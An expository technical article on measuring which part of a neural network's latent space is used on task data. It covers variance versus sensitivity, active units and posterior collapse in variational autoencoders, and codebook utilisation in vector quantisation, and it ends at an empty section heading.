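# Estimating which part of a neural network's latent space is used on task data

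## What it means for a network to use part of its latent space

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes another list on, and the layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers. Some networks have an explicit encoder, which condenses each input into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which uses that list to rebuild the input or make a prediction. The list that an encoder or a hidden layer produces for one input is a latent code, though some encoders produce a symbol from a fixed table instead. All the codes that the layer could hold make up its latent space. The length of the list is the nominal dimension, d, which the designers choose before training starts. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, list d = 768 for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 3,584 for Qwen-2.5-7B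 and 8,192 for Llama-3.1-70B.

Real inputs seldom fill such a space. Their codes may lie mostly along a few directions, and later layers may respond to only some of those. The size of the used part matters to engineers who want a smaller network and to researchers who want to know what a network computes and where. Many methods estimate this size, but their results differ. Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) remark in *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality* that estimates of the relevant dimension often vary widely even within a single study. Some of the disagreement is statistical, but much of it arises because "use" has at least three different meanings.

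### The codes that occur

The usage set of a layer is the set of latent codes that occur when the network runs on inputs from a stated task distribution, such as encyclopedia articles or photographs of handwritten digits. It depends on both the layer and the inputs.

Work on variational autoencoders has a close relative of this idea. A variational autoencoder is an encoder and decoder pair in which the encoder assigns each input a small cloud of possible codes, a probability distribution q(z | x), in place of a single code. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) defines the aggregate posterior as the average of these clouds over a dataset of N inputs:

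q(z) = (1/N) Σᵢ q(z | xᵢ)

If the clouds are Gaussian, as they usually are, this distribution has some density at every point, so the usage set is, taken literally, the whole space. *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision* (2019) avoids this by keeping only the region where the density is above a threshold. The threshold is chosen so that the region holds at least 1 − ε of the probability, where ε is a tolerance. With ε = 0.05, the region contains at least 95% of the codes. It may have holes or consist of separate pieces.

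The decoder's behavior outside that region is largely accidental. *Taming VAEs* (2018) shows that the training objective does not constrain the decoder where almost no codes fall. Autoencoders without the variational penalty have the same problem. According to *From optimal transport to generative modeling* (2017), their training codes often fall in separate zones, with gaps between them where the decoder was never trained.

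### Directions, spread and slope

Most estimates replace the usage set with something simpler, the directions along which its codes spread. The variance of a coordinate is its mean squared distance from its average, and the covariance of two coordinates measures how far they rise and fall together. The activation covariance Σ collects all of these in one d × d matrix:

Σ = E[(z − μ)(z − μ)ᵀ]

Here z is a code, μ is the mean code and E is the average over the task data. A direction is a vector v of length 1, which generally mixes several coordinates. Projecting z − μ onto v gives the number vᵀ(z − μ), whose variance over the data is vᵀΣv. The eigenvectors of Σ are d perpendicular directions along which the codes vary without correlation, and each eigenvector's eigenvalue λ is the variance along it. Sorted from largest eigenvalue to smallest, these directions are the principal components.

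The used subspace is the smallest linear subspace, around the mean code, that accounts for usage up to a stated tolerance. A common version, given in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues, 2026), takes the smallest k for which the k largest eigenvalues add up to at least a fraction ρ of the total variance. Every method needs a tolerance, because without one every layer would use all of its dimensions. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) points out that a matrix of this kind, computed from real activations, never has eigenvalues of exactly zero.

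The choice of data matters at least as much. Masoomi and colleagues computed the effective dimension of a language model's hidden states as it wrote out the solution to one problem. On 86 mathematics problems and three sizes of Qwen2.5 model, harder problems gave higher dimensions. The measure separated hard from easy problems with a score of 0.90 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Including or excluding the first position in a text can also overturn the result. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found 97% of the variance along a single direction when they included the first position and 3% when they excluded it. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the figure was still 99.7% with the first position excluded. The result also depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, the leading direction held 93–94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the last layer. A statement that a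 model "uses k dimensions" therefore means very little unless it specifies the data, the token positions and the layer.

Spread describes the codes that arrive at a layer, while the Jacobian J describes how the network's output responds to changes in them. The entry of J in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as coordinate j of the code changes. Moving a code a small distance δ along a direction v changes the output by about δJv, so the length of Jv is the network's sensitivity to v at that code. Averaging JᵀJ over the data gives the gradient covariance G, which ranks directions by how strongly the output responds to them, as Σ ranks them by spread.

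### Occupied, read and needed

A direction in latent space is occupied if the codes vary along it on the task data. It is read if changing the code along it changes later computation. It is needed if replacing each code's value along it with the mean lowers task performance.

A direction is needed only if it is both occupied and read. If the codes never vary along a direction, replacing their component along it with the mean changes nothing, and if nothing downstream responds to the direction, the replacement does not affect the output. A direction can be occupied and read but still not be needed, because another direction carries the same information or because the task does not depend on the output it affects.

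A hypothetical network with four latent coordinates shows how much the three can differ. The coordinates vary independently, with variances 100, 1, 0.04 and 0, and the decoder has three outputs: 3z₂, 10z₃ and 5z₄. Multiplying a quantity by a constant *a* multiplies its variance by *a*², which gives the fourth column below.

| Coordinate | Variance of the code | Output | Variance of the output | Occupied | Read |
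|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 100 | none | 0 | yes | no |
| z₂ | 1 | 3z₂ | 9 | yes | yes |
| z₃ | 0.04 | 10z₃ | 4 | yes | yes |
| z₄ | 0 | 5z₄ | 0 | no | yes |

The coordinates z₁, z₂ and z₃ vary, while z₂, z₃ and z₄ affect the output, so only z₂ and z₃ do both. Because z₁ has 99% of the variance (100 out of 101.04), a method that keeps 95% of the variance would keep z₁, which has no effect on the output, and discard the rest. Ranking by slope alone does better but puts z₄, which never varies, ahead of z₂. Multiplying each coordinate's variance by its squared slope gives 0, 9, 4 and 0, which correctly identifies z₂ and z₃ in this example. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) likewise expresses the importance of a direction as its variance times its sensitivity. The matrix product ΣG extends the idea to coordinates that vary together.

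Which coordinates are needed depends on the task. If all three outputs must be correct, z₂ and z₃ are both needed, because fixing z₂ at its mean removes 9 of the 13 units of output variance and fixing z₃ at its mean removes the other 4. If only the first output matters, z₃ is not needed, although it is occupied and read as much as before.

The names for the two idle coordinates come from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They call a subspace causally disconnected, like z₁, if setting the code's component in it to any value leaves the output unchanged. They call it dormant, like z₄, if swapping in values from other task inputs almost never matters but some other value would change the output substantially. Dormancy therefore depends on the input distribution, and a direction that is dormant on one task may affect the output on another. In their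 smaller example, an input x produces the hidden code (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues concede that this division is artificial, since rotating the hidden layer assigns the same roles to different directions. The four-coordinate network avoids this problem only because its spread and its slopes line up with the same axes.

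Most of these rows have counterparts in real networks. The architecture alone can create unread directions. In GPT-2, the feed-forward part of each layer computes 3,072 hidden numbers and then multiplies them by a matrix with 768 rows. As Makelov and colleagues note, such a matrix must send at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. The codes can vary widely in those dimensions, which make up at least three quarters of the space, without affecting anything downstream.

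Directions that dominate the variance, as z₁ does, are also common. Delisle and Tan report that in the middle layers of the language models they studied, one direction holds 70–99.9% of the variance. This variance comes from a few extremely large values that the models use to create attention sinks, which are positions in the text that draw attention more or less regardless of content. So a huge variance is not evidence that a direction is useless or that it carries most of the information, and Σ alone is not enough to determine either.

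A network can also rely on information that accounts for little of the variance, as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) clearly demonstrate in *Representation biases*. They trained a small network to classify two properties of its input, one simple and one highly nonlinear, and it got both right on unseen data. In the last hidden layer, the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one for about 5%, although the final step treats the two in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues accept a pattern of activity as a representation only if one can decode the information from it and if intervening on it changes behaviour as expected, which in the terms used here means that it must be both occupied and read.

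Knowing what function a network computes is also not enough to infer which part of its latent space it uses. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) proves that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different hidden representations, and different functions with the same representations.

It is less clear how common dormant directions are. Bushnaq and colleagues give a reason to expect few. If the codes never vary along a direction in training, the weights that read it are useless, and weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, should push them towards zero. This argument covers only directions that are silent on all the training data. Many more directions are silent on a narrow task, but the weights that read them are still useful on other data. Dormant directions matter for experiments because an intervention can write into one and produce an effect that,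 according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), the network itself "does not produce".

### Sets, spans and features

A usage set can have far fewer dimensions than the subspace it spans. A circle spans a two-dimensional plane, for example, but one number, the angle, is enough to locate a point on it. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a set locally, even if the set is curved, so the circle's intrinsic dimension is one. A used subspace contains all the codes, but it usually also contains many points that never occur, as the plane contains the centre of the circle.

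In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found a case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. The researchers averaged the residual stream, the vector that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, separately for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. Within those six dimensions, the points lay along a twisting curve, so a single number is enough to specify a position on it. A sparse dictionary, a method that breaks activations down into many rarely active components called features, covered the same curve with ten features, each active over its own range of counts. The size of the part used is therefore one, six or ten, depending on whether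 we count the numbers needed to specify a position on the curve, the main dimensions the curve spans, or the dictionary features that cover it.

The same experiment shows that whether a subspace is needed depends on the task. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the subspace, the model's predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break but hardly changed elsewhere. The damage would look small if averaged over ordinary text. Gulati and colleagues illustrate the general point with an example from mechanics, where the variables that predict a body's position are different from those that record its shape.

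Features can outnumber intrinsic dimensions, as when ten features represent one quantity. They can also outnumber the dimensions of the whole space, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two coordinates and recover them with a nonlinear filter. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The network can tolerate the resulting interference between features if they are seldom active together. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. An estimate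 of 50 used dimensions therefore does not limit the number of features to 50.

### The dimension of a parameter update

Research on training uses "intrinsic dimension" differently, to mean a count of parameters. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) defines it by writing the network's parameters as θ = θ₀ + P(θ_d), where θ₀ holds the starting values, θ_d is a short list of trainable numbers, and P maps these to changes across all the network's parameters. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the length of the shortest θ_d that reaches a target performance.

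Training can be confined to very few dimensions of a network's weight space. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) reported training a small image classifier within 15 dimensions. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers, which brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, to 91% on a set of school mathematics problems. Those 13 numbers describe a change to the weights, not the dimension of the model's hidden states, which can still spread over any part of a space with thousands of coordinates. Masoomi and colleagues make the same distinction between their measure, which comes from the hidden states of a single run, and the fine-tuning measure, which requires training.

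The two quantities are related in one case, when the codes at some layer have no variance along a direction. The weights applied to that direction can then take any value without affecting the output on those data, and Bushnaq and colleagues count one such free parameter for every unit in the next layer. In the four-coordinate network, the factor 5 in front of z₄ is a free parameter of this kind, so changing it to 500 would not affect the output on those data.

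## Active units in variational autoencoders

Counting used coordinates one at a time makes sense only if the used directions align with the coordinates. In most networks they need not, but the training objective of a variational autoencoder favours alignment. It also makes the unused coordinates easy to recognise. Researchers have therefore counted the used coordinates of these networks since at least 2015, and the counts show how much an estimate can depend on the threshold, the training objective and whether activity is measured across the dataset or per input.

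### The cost of keeping a coordinate open

For each input x, the encoder of a variational autoencoder produces two numbers per latent coordinate, a mean μⱼ(x) and a variance σⱼ²(x). The decoder does not receive the mean itself. It receives a random draw, zⱼ = μⱼ(x) + σⱼ(x)ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with variance 1. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction from the noisy code. The second, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the cloud of codes for x lies from a fixed reference distribution p(z), called the prior. The prior is normally a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate, and the penalty is then a sum over coordinates of

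½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

This penalty is zero only when the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, so that the coordinate has the same noise distribution for every input. To carry information, a coordinate needs means that differ between inputs and a variance small enough that the noise does not hide those differences, and both raise the penalty. For example, if the encoder variance is 0.01 and the squared means average 0.99, the coordinate adds 2.3 nats per input to the penalty (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Using the coordinate improves the overall objective only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than that.

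During training, the decoder tends to stop using coordinates that don't help enough. Asperti (2018) describes this as a vicious circle in *Sparsity in Variational Autoencoders*. The network gives less weight to a coordinate that helps only moderately, and the penalty then pushes its mean towards 0 and its variance towards 1. That makes the coordinate noisier and even less helpful, until the decoder ignores it. This is called posterior collapse because the encoder's distribution for the coordinate (the posterior) has become identical to the prior for every input. Usually only some coordinates collapse, but a heavy enough penalty makes them all collapse.

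Asperti also induced a collapse by adding increasing noise to one coordinate of a model trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The model had one epoch of training to adapt after each increase. Coordinates that were already closed had to stay closed, since otherwise one of them would have taken over. At first the network enlarged the coordinate's means to distinguish them from the noise, which raised the KL penalty. Once that penalty exceeded the benefit to reconstruction, the variance rose sharply towards 1 and the benefit vanished. When Asperti removed the noise, the network began to use the coordinate again after several epochs, so collapse is at least partly reversible.

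The penalty also fixes the scale of every coordinate. Suppose we multiply a coordinate's means and standard deviations by √a and let the decoder divide by √a. The reconstruction does not change, but the average penalty becomes ½(a(M + S) − log a) plus a constant, where M is the average squared mean and S is the average encoder variance. This is smallest at a = 1/(M + S), so M + S = 1 in a fully trained network. The decoder can also undo a constant shift of the means, so the penalty brings their average to zero, and M is then the variance of the encoded mean across inputs. Asperti derives the same rule slightly differently. In two trained models with 16 coordinates each, M + S averaged 0.997.

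### The activity statistic

The usual definition of an active unit comes from Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*. They reasoned that if a coordinate u encodes something useful about the data, its distribution should change with the input, and they measured the change by

A_u = Var_x(E[u | x])

Here E[u | x] is the mean that the encoder assigns to u for input x, and the variance is over the dataset. A unit is active if A_u is above 0.01. Because M + S = 1, A_u is roughly the share of the coordinate's total variance that depends on the input, and the rest is noise. The threshold is therefore very low, at about 1% of the variance. If the encoder variance is the same for all inputs, a unit exactly at the threshold contributes only 0.005 nats to the KL term.

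Burda and colleagues trained models with 50 latent units on MNIST and on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Only 19 units were active on MNIST and 28 on Omniglot. Adding more latent units did not increase the number of active ones. In models with two layers of latent variables, the upper layer always had fewer than 10 active units out of 50.

Burda and colleagues gave two reasons to trust the threshold. In every model they examined, the values of A_u formed two widely separated groups, so moving the threshold within the gap would not have changed the count. They also removed all the inactive units and re-evaluated the models. The log-likelihood of the test images changed by less than 0.06 nats in every case, against a total of about 87 nats per image for the basic MNIST model. This small ablation test shows that the inactive units are not needed, but they did not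 report removing active units, so it does not establish whether all 19 of those are needed.

The same paper asked whether units close because the optimiser gets stuck or because the objective favours closing them. Its title refers to a modified objective, which draws k codes per input instead of one and averages their weights before taking the logarithm:

L_k = E[log (1/k) Σᵢ p(x, zᵢ)/q(zᵢ | x)]

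With k = 1 this is the ordinary objective, which severely penalises any draw that explains the input badly and so favours models whose codes a simple encoder can predict reliably. With larger k, a few good draws are enough to avoid a severe penalty. Raising k from 1 to 50 increased the number of active units from 19 to 25 on MNIST and from 28 to 41 on Omniglot, and improved the likelihood on both.

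Burda and colleagues then continued training the two MNIST models, each with the other's objective. The ordinary model went from 19 active units to 22, and the importance-weighted model from 25 to 23. An optimiser's failure to activate unused units would not explain the second change, in which further training deactivated units that were already in use. The objective therefore seems to be the main cause of inactive units, but not the only one, since neither model reached the count that its new objective had produced from scratch (25 and 19, respectively).

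### A closed form for linear models

If the decoder is linear, we can calculate in advance which units will close. Take one principal component of the data, with variance λ, and assign it one latent coordinate with encoder variance s. By the scale rule, the encoded mean has variance 1 − s. The best linear decoder then reconstructs the component with a mean squared error of λs, while the KL cost is ½ log(1/s). If the model assumes output noise of variance σ² and multiplies the KL term by a weight β, as the variant called a β-VAE does, the coordinate adds this much to the loss:

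λs/(2σ²) + (β/2) log(1/s)

The minimum is at s = βσ²/λ, or at s = 1 if that ratio is above 1. Writing c for the cut-off βσ², the activity of coordinate j is

Aⱼ = 1 − c/λⱼ if λⱼ > c, and 0 otherwise

Sicks, Korn and Schwaar (2021) derive this formula for the whole linear model in *A Generalised Linear Model Framework for β-Variational Autoencoders*. It is exact for Gaussian outputs and approximate for binary and count data, which have their own cut-offs. For c = 1 and components with variances 10, 2 and 0.5, the formula gives the following values.

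| Variance of the component, λ | Encoder variance | Activity, A | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two units are active. The third component varies in the data, but its variance is below the cut-off, so encoding it would increase the total loss. With c = 0.25, the activities would be 0.975, 0.875 and 0.5, and all three units would be active on the same data. The number of active units is therefore the number of components that exceed a noise level, which the designer partly sets. Sicks and colleagues note that many implementations set this level implicitly, because using an unscaled squared-error loss is equivalent to assuming σ² = ½.

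In *Exploring coupled tropical Pacific variability within a Multi-branch β-Variational Autoencoder* (Wisinski, Molina and colleagues, 2026), the number of active coordinates depends on the designer's choice of β as well as on the climate data. The model compresses monthly maps of sea temperature, ocean heat and cloud-related radiation into 20 coordinates. Values of β between 0.01 and 1 concentrated the information in fewer coordinates, so Wisinski and colleagues chose β = 0.0005 to spread it out. They then looked for inactive coordinates using the variance of the encoded means, which is the Burda statistic.

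A common remedy for collapse is annealing, which changes β gradually during training. The formula depends only on the last value of β, which suggests that annealing does not change the final number of active units if training runs long enough and does not get stuck. That condition matters because Burda and colleagues found that optimisation has some effect.

Sicks and colleagues compared the formula with trained models on MNIST, using 40 latent coordinates and six values of β from 1 to 20. They measured the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the predicted and actual histograms of activity. With a linear decoder, the average distance was 0.24 at β = 1 and at most 0.05 at the other values. With a deeper, nonlinear decoder, it reached 0.55, because the network could represent the digits with fewer coordinates and left more of them inactive than the formula predicted. They therefore recommend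 the formula as a lower estimate of the number of inactive units.

Their solution also explains why it is meaningful to count the coordinates of a variational autoencoder. If the encoder's noise can be correlated across coordinates, a linear model fits equally well under every rotation of the latent space. Most variational autoencoders force the noise to be independent across coordinates, which makes the columns of the decoder's weight matrix perpendicular and aligns the coordinates with the principal components. An ordinary hidden layer has no such constraint, so the directions it uses have to be found from the covariance of its activations.

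### Testing the encoder variance instead

A unit's encoder variance can also show whether it is active. If the scale rule holds, the variance of a unit's mean and its average encoder variance sum to 1, so an active unit should have a low encoder variance and a passive unit should have one near 1. Zheng, He and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Manifold Dimensions with Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, call a unit active if its encoder variance is below 0.05.

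The two tests measure the same quantity, one as A and the other as 1 − A, but their usual thresholds are far apart. An encoder variance of 0.05 corresponds to A = 0.95 and a KL divergence of about 1.5 nats, roughly 300 times the divergence at A = 0.01. In the linear model, a component passes the Burda test if λ exceeds 1.01c, but passes the encoder-variance test only if λ exceeds 20c. None of the three components in the table above would pass the encoder-variance test.

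The stricter threshold makes sense in the setting Zheng and colleagues designed it for. They consider data with D coordinates that lie exactly on a smooth curved surface of dimension r, and a model that learns its own output noise γ. Since perfect reconstruction is possible, the best γ shrinks towards zero. As it does, each of the D output coordinates improves the objective by about ½ log(1/γ), and each active latent coordinate worsens it by about the same amount. The best model therefore uses as few active coordinates as perfect reconstruction allows. Zheng and colleagues prove that this number is r, if the latent space has at least r coordinates and training finds the global optimum. As γ approaches zero, so does the encoder variance of active units, but not that of inactive ones.

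The count of active units was tested on synthetic data, made by drawing r hidden variables, mixing them with a random matrix and passing the results through a nonlinear function. In one case with six hidden variables, 30 observed coordinates and 20 latent ones, six encoder variances ended between 0.0018 and 0.0141 and the other 14 were all 1.0000, so any threshold between 0.02 and 0.99 would have given the correct count. Across the runs with 20 or 30 observed coordinates and 20 latent ones, the count was always correct for 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 hidden variables. With only 10 observed coordinates, the model found 7 of 8 hidden variables and 8 of 10. With five latent coordinates, the count was five whatever the true number, because the count cannot exceed the nominal dimension.

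The theorem describes the global optimum, which training does not always reach. On data with 10 hidden variables, Zheng and colleagues varied only the starting value of γ. The ordinary variational autoencoder ended with 10 active units when log γ started at −20, 8 when it started at 0, 3 when it started at 10, and 1 when it started at 20. A low count can therefore mean that the data are simple or that training went badly. The loss helps distinguish these cases, since the runs with 3 and 1 active units also had much worse losses.

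### Mean codes and sampled codes

An inactive unit appears to vary in its sampled code but not in its mean code. The mean code μ(x) is nearly constant, with a variance close to 0. The sampled code z, which the decoder receives, has a variance close to 1, all of it noise. A researcher who computes the activation covariance from sampled codes will find variance in every coordinate, even those that carry no information. In the terms of the previous section, the sampled code occupies an inactive direction but the decoder does not read it. Asperti demonstrated this with the MNIST model by generating digits from random codes, then generating them again with the inactive coordinates set to zero. The two sets of images were indistinguishable.

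For an active unit the encoder noise is small, so the mean and sampled codes nearly coincide. Bonheme and Grzes (2021), in *Be More Active!*, used this difference between active and passive units to explain why earlier work had found mean codes more correlated across coordinates than sampled ones. In 9,000 trained models, covering five types of variational autoencoder and six image datasets, the excess correlation came mostly from passive units. When they compared only active units, the mean and sampled codes had similar scores.

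Passive means can be strongly correlated with active ones because the KL term penalises their size, not their correlation. A mean that varies by 0.01 adds almost nothing to the KL term, even if it copies another coordinate exactly. The decoder cannot use such a copy because the sampling noise is 100 times larger, but a separate classifier that reads the means directly can. Bonheme and Grzes trained simple classifiers on the passive units of models fitted to dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes. The classifiers did no better than chance on sampled codes but beat chance on mean codes, by a margin that grew with the weight on the KL term. A successful classifier is therefore not evidence that the decoder uses a coordinate. Bonheme and Grzes suggest removing the passive units before giving mean codes to other algorithms.

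Spectral estimates also depend on whether they use sampled or mean codes. Bonheme and Grzes computed the effective rank, a soft count of directions based on the entropy of the spectrum, for models with 10 latent coordinates. It was close to 10 for sampled codes and close to 10 minus the number of passive units for mean codes, so the mean codes gave the more useful estimate.

### When the threshold changes the count

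Using 0.01 as the threshold does not affect the count when the activities fall into two widely separated groups. Asperti reports values for each unit of a model trained on images of one to three white tiles on a black background. Eight of its 16 units had a variance of the mean between 0.80 and 1.02, and the other eight were all below 0.0002. Any threshold between 0.0002 and 0.80 therefore gives eight active units. The encoder variances of those eight units ranged from 0.012 to 0.238, and only three were below 0.05. The two customary tests thus give counts of eight and three for the same trained network. They disagree because the 0.05 cutoff falls in the middle of the active group. A cutoff of 0.5 on the encoder variance would also give eight.

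Some models have no gap between active and inactive units. *All-Atom GPCR-Ligand Dynamics Simulation via a Residual Latent Flow Model* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a variational autoencoder for the motion of a large family of drug-target proteins and the molecules that bind to them, with three latent coordinates per atom. On 115 test trajectories, 92.2% of these coordinates were active at a threshold of 0.01, but only 43.5% at 0.05. Nearly half of the coordinates therefore have activity between these two thresholds, both of which look reasonable.

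The statistic in that study differs slightly from the usual one. Zhang and colleagues centre the prior for each atom on the atom's actual position, with a variance of 16 square ångströms, and divide the variance of the encoded mean over time by 16. The thresholds of 0.01 and 0.05 then correspond to typical movements of about 0.4 and 0.9 ångströms, so the raw count partly measures how much the atoms move. Even a completely collapsed encoder, which returned only the prior, would seem active because its means would follow the atoms. To correct for this, they subtract the atom's position from the encoded mean before computing the variance. The active share becomes 80.6% at 0.01 and 36.0% at 0.05. The corrected statistic is closer in meaning to A_u because it is zero under collapse, but it is just as sensitive to the threshold, so in a case like this the full distribution of activities is more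 informative than any single count.

Even clear gaps do not make counts comparable between models. MNIST is the best example, because so many researchers have used it.

| Model trained on MNIST | Nominal dimension | Active units | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burda and colleagues, ordinary objective | 50 | 19 | A_u above 0.01 |
| Burda and colleagues, importance-weighted, k = 50 | 50 | 25 | A_u above 0.01 |
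| Asperti, fully connected network | 16 | 8 | inspection of both variances |
| Asperti, convolutional network | 16 | 13 | inspection |
| Zheng and colleagues, independent encoder noise | 32 | 13 | encoder variance below 0.05 |
| Zheng and colleagues, correlated encoder noise | 32 | 8 | encoder variance below 0.05 |

The number of active units ranges from 8 to 25 for the same digits. The choice of test explains little of this range, since counts differ even between models assessed by the same researchers. The architecture, the objective and the form of the encoder's noise all affect the count. An active-unit count therefore describes one trained model and is weak evidence about the dimension of the data.

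The number of active units is also poor evidence of a model's quality. Burda and colleagues speculated that more active units reflect a richer representation, since the count and the likelihood rose together in their experiments. Asperti instead sees inactive units as a useful form of regularisation that shows when a latent space is larger than necessary. The last two rows of the table support Asperti on this point. When Zheng and colleagues allowed correlated noise, the number of active units fell from 13 to 8, while the reconstruction error fell from 7.6 to 4.5 and the overall loss also improved.

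### Active for the dataset or for one input

A_u describes a whole dataset, but a unit may be active for some inputs and passive for others. Suppose a unit is active for a fraction p of the inputs, where its mean varies around zero with a variance of about 1, and passive for the rest. Then A_u is about p, and the average encoder variance is about 1 − p. The unit passes the Burda test if it is active for more than 1% of the inputs, but it passes the encoder-variance test, applied to the average variance, only if it is active for more than 95%.

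The two tests can disagree about every unit. If there are ten equally common kinds of input and each uses its own five of 50 coordinates, every unit has A_u ≈ 0.1 and an average encoder variance of about 0.9. The Burda test then counts 50 active units and the averaged encoder-variance test counts none, although each input uses exactly five. Recording the encoder variance separately for each input would recover the five.

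Bonheme and Grzes found units of this type in practice and call them mixed. They identify them by an encoder variance that is near 0 for some inputs and near 1 for others. In a β-VAE with 10 coordinates, trained on dSprites with β = 8, they found four active units, three mixed and three passive. The encoded means of a mixed unit have a sharp peak at zero, from the inputs for which it is passive, and a broad spread from the others. In its sampled codes, noise hides the peak. Mixed units also carry information that the decoder needs. Classifiers trained on sampled codes were as accurate as those trained on the full code only when they had both the active and the mixed units.

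A standard decoder makes it hard to close a unit for only some inputs, because a closed unit still delivers noise of variance 1, which the decoder has to suppress for exactly those inputs. Zheng and colleagues studied this with conditional variational autoencoders, in which the encoder and decoder also receive side information such as a class label. They generated five classes of data, with one, two, three, four and five hidden variables, and gave the model 40 latent coordinates. With a standard decoder, the model used four active units for every class, which was correct for only one of them. When they added a layer that let the decoder switch coordinates on and off according to the class, the model used the correct number for each class.

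Side information can also replace latent coordinates. Zheng and colleagues used data with 10 hidden variables and supplied 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 of them directly to the decoder. The model kept 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 units active, respectively. A coordinate that repeats information the decoder already has increases the KL penalty without improving reconstruction, so it becomes inactive, even though the variable it would have encoded still affects the output.

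## Counting the entries of a discrete codebook that are used

Counting active units requires a threshold, because a continuous coordinate can vary by any amount. Some encoders instead produce a symbol from a finite table, so the usage set is the list of symbols that occur on the task data. The length of this list depends on how much data the researcher examines, even though counting it seems to require no threshold. Networks with equal counts can also use their symbols very differently.

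### From a vector to an entry

Most such encoders use vector quantisation. The network has a codebook of K vectors, e₁ to e_K, which it learns together with the encoder and decoder. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, describe the steps for an image. First the encoder produces a grid of vectors, one for each region of the image. For each vector z, the quantiser then finds the nearest entry:

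r = argmin_k ‖z − e_k‖²

The index r is the latent code for that position. The decoder receives e_r in place of z and rebuilds the image from the grid of entries. The quantisation error is the average squared distance between z and e_r, and it measures the detail lost by replacing z with e_r.

Each entry has a region of the encoder's output space, made up of the points closer to it than to any other entry. An entry is unused if no encoder output falls in its region.

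### Utilisation rate and perplexity

Suppose that a dataset yields N codes and that entry k accounts for a share p_k of them. Two statistics summarise these shares:

U = (number of entries with p_k > 0) / K

PPL = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k)

U is the utilisation rate, the share of entries that are used at least once. PPL is the codebook perplexity, the exponential of the entropy of the distribution of entries used. The effective rank of a continuous code applies the same formula to a spectrum. Perplexity ranges from 1, when only one entry is used, to K, the number of entries in the codebook, when all are used equally often. If only m entries are used, each equally often, perplexity is m, so Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026), in *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, interpret it as an effective number of active entries. *Protein Structure Tokenization via Geometric Byte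 Pair Encoding* (2025) also reports PPL/K, which allows comparisons between codebooks of different sizes.

Either statistic can mislead on its own. Fang and colleagues illustrate this with codebooks of ten entries, and the table gives calculated values for similar cases.

| Choices among ten entries | Utilisation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All ten equally common | 100% | 10 |
| One chosen 9,982 times in 10,000, the others twice each | 100% | 1.02 |
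| One chosen half the time, the others sharing the rest equally | 100% | 6 |
| Six equally common, four never chosen | 60% | 6 |

The first two codebooks have the same utilisation rate, although the second almost always produces the same symbol. The last two have the same perplexity, but one has four unused entries.

### Why entries fall out of use

Codebook collapse occurs when a few entries are chosen nearly all the time and most are never chosen. In *Beyond Stationarity*, Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026) attribute it to changes in the encoder during training. In the standard method, each training step moves only the chosen entries, towards the encoder outputs that selected them. The step also updates the encoder, which shifts its outputs for every input, including inputs outside the current batch. Outputs near an unchosen entry may then become closer to a neighbouring entry. If no later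 output selects the unchosen entry, it never moves again.

The standard loss for vector quantisation does not penalise the use of an entry, whereas in posterior collapse the training objective penalises the use of a coordinate. According to Fang and colleagues, minimising the quantisation error necessarily brings every entry into use. A low count of used entries is therefore more likely to indicate a training problem than an efficient code.

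Their experiments on photographs of faces support this reading. With the plain method, utilisation was 3.8% for a codebook of 16,384 entries, 1.2% for 50,000 and 0.6% for 100,000. Each figure corresponds to about 600 used entries, so utilisation fell only because the codebook grew. Similarly, adding latent units left the number of active units unchanged in Burda and colleagues' experiments. When Fang and colleagues added a loss that matches the distribution of the entries to that of the encoder outputs, the network used all 100,000 entries, with a perplexity of 93,153, and its reconstructions improved. The photographs were the same, so neither 600 nor 100,000 measures how varied they are.

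### A comparison from a recommendation system

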